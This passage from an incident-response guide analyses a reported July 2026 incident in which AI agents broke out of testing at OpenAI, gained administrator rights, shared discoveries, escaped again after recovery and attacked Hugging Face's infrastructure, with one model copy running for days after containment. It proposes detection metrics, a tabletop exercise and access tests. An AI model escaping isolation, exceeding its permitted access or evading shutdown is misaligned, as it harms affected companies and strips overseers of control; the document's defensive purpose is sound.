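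| Measure | Start and end | Result | What the figure hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first detection | 26 June 20:15 to 5 July 19:50 | 8 days 23 hours 35 minutes | A tool had raised an alert on 27 June |
| OpenAI, first recovery | 5 July 19:50 to 6 July 01:16 | 5 hours 26 minutes | Agents got out again less than two days later |
| OpenAI, second detection | 8 July 00:06 to 19 July 12:03 | 11 days 11 hours 57 minutes | OpenAI did not connect the alert with Hugging Face until 20 July |
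| OpenAI, second containment | 19 July 12:03 to 20 July 00:55 | 12 hours 52 minutes | One checkpoint of the model family ran until 29 July |
| OpenAI, second recovery | No published end | Unknown | Some work may never resume in its old form |
| Hugging Face, detection | 11 July 04:38 to Saturday afternoon or Monday | About 10 hours, or at least 43 | Software may have flagged the attack long before a person recognised it |
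| Hugging Face, containment | Detection to 13 July 14:14 | About 48 hours, or at most 14 | The end is the last recorded action, not the moment when staff cut access |
| Hugging Face, recovery | No published end | Unknown | Machines, secrets and customer services may have recovered at different times |

Hugging Face's first two intervals, the time to detection and the time from detection to containment, add up to 57 hours and 36 minutes regardless of which moment counts as detection. This matches the company's statement in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* that the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. Moving the moment of detection from Saturday to Monday makes detection look slower and containment look faster, but doesn't change how long the agent had. The combined figure is more useful for comparing incidents because a company can't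 improve it by redefining detection.

The starting point of an interval matters just as much. For OpenAI, the interval is 90 days if measured from the first unexpected file on 20 April to the alert of 19 July, but less than 28 hours if measured from when agents gained administrator rights on 26 June to the port-sweep alert. A company should therefore publish the times of the events as well as the intervals.

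A company should count a recovery as complete only when the watch period has ended, and should keep counting the recovery time if the attacker returns. Otherwise, a quarterly report could show a fast recovery even though the attacker came back. By that definition, OpenAI's recovery from the compromise it found on 5 July was still unfinished on 20 July.

### Measures designed for AI agents

Hatagale, who writes for a security-testing firm, suggests measuring detection by the number of actions an attacker completes before an alert, because agents can take so many actions in an hour. The daily counts in noze's summary of Hugging Face's report allow a rough calculation.

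| Date | Actions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 4,914 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 12,591 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 16,483 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 17,613 |

The agents had completed between 28% and 71% of their actions if Hugging Face detected the attack on Saturday 11 July, and at least 94% if it detected the attack on Monday. On the Saturday, each hour's delay in paging someone gave the agents time for about 320 more actions on average.

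The total number of actions is a poor measure of Hugging Face's performance, however. The security firm Anzenna warns that Hugging Face's controls could not have detected many of them. Those of 9 and 10 July mostly took place at OpenAI and on another company's machines. Most of the rest failed, and a patient attacker could do more damage with fewer actions. Action counts are more useful in tests. A company can replay a recorded attack, note which action first triggers an alert, and replay the attack after changing its monitoring. It should also replay ordinary work to see how many false alarms the same rules produce.

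Another possible measure is how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. OpenAI found that this rate could fall more than a hundredfold in ExploitGym when it gave the model the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. But even a very low rate can be too high when many agents run at once. If each of 700 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of breaking out, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would succeed. The agents in July also shared their discoveries, so one success could help all the others. A company can use this rate to decide whether a model is ready for a supervised trial, but it still needs isolation that does not depend on the model's behaviour.

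The most useful new measure may be the time until the last copy of a dangerous model stops running. At OpenAI this took about ten days from the alert of 19 July. The measure has a clear end point, and a company can shorten the time by keeping a better inventory. It can also rehearse the shutdown without an attack by asking staff to find and stop every copy of a harmless test model.

### A one-hour exercise on a stolen checkpoint

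In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident without touching real systems. Microsoft recommends at least one a year with a scenario specific to AI. That is a low minimum for a company whose staff and models change every few months, and a one-hour exercise is short enough to hold every quarter.

In this exercise, someone may have stolen a 1-terabyte checkpoint of an unreleased model. The players are an on-call analyst, a machine-learning engineer, a lawyer, a press officer, an executive and someone qualified to act as incident commander. A facilitator reads out each event and records what the players decide.

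| Minute | Event | The team passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The account of an engineer on holiday has read files in checkpoint storage | Someone blocks the account, declares an incident and names a commander within five minutes |
| 8 | A colleague writes that it was only a backup | They ask for the backup's record, phone the engineer and keep the block in place |
| 16 | Logs show 80 minutes of traffic to an unknown address at 1 gigabit per second | They calculate that up to 600 gigabytes left, or 60% of the checkpoint, and look for a second route |
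| 24 | The hosted AI model refuses to analyse the intruder's code | They know who can start the tested substitute, and where it runs |
| 32 | A journalist asks whether the weights are safe | The answer goes no further than the logs, and the lawyer names the first reporting deadline |
| 40 | The executive wants to reopen the research cluster within the hour | The commander asks for the evidence for each recovery stage and refuses if any is missing |

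The players spend the last 12 minutes agreeing on actions, each with an owner and a deadline. A team that fails the first or last event should repeat the exercise within a month, even if it passes the others, because OpenAI's worst decisions in June and July were to let a test continue and to resume testing too soon.

Later exercises can use other scenarios from the Cloud Security Alliance's list, such as several serious breaches at once or an agent that attacks another company. The facilitator should change the events each time so that players learn the method instead of memorizing the answers.

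### Testing whether the outside team can log in

The company should test its retained response team's access every quarter, and after any change to its login system, because a tabletop exercise cannot reveal an expired account or a wrong telephone number.

1. Call the team's emergency number at night, without telling the investigators in advance. The firm's management should know that tests will take place, but not when.
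2. Ask for an investigator who did not help to set up the access.
3. Have the on-duty staff enable the dormant accounts without using the company's normal login system, which an intruder might control.
4. Ask the investigator to log in to one of the reserved clean machines, find a named test event in the storage logs and save a copy of the entry with its hash.
5. Ask the investigator to try to change the same log entry. The attempt should fail.
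6. Disable the accounts, and check that they no longer work.

The team passes if it completes the fourth step within the response time in its contract. Returning the call is not enough. The company should record the time of each step, because its own staff may cause a delay.

Engineers also need a practical test. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to test rapid recovery from known-good images. An AI company can rebuild one serving machine from its image, load the signed weights and send it prompts with known answers. It can then rebuild ten machines at once to see whether the rebuilds slow each other down, which gives a much better estimate of how long restoring the whole service would take.
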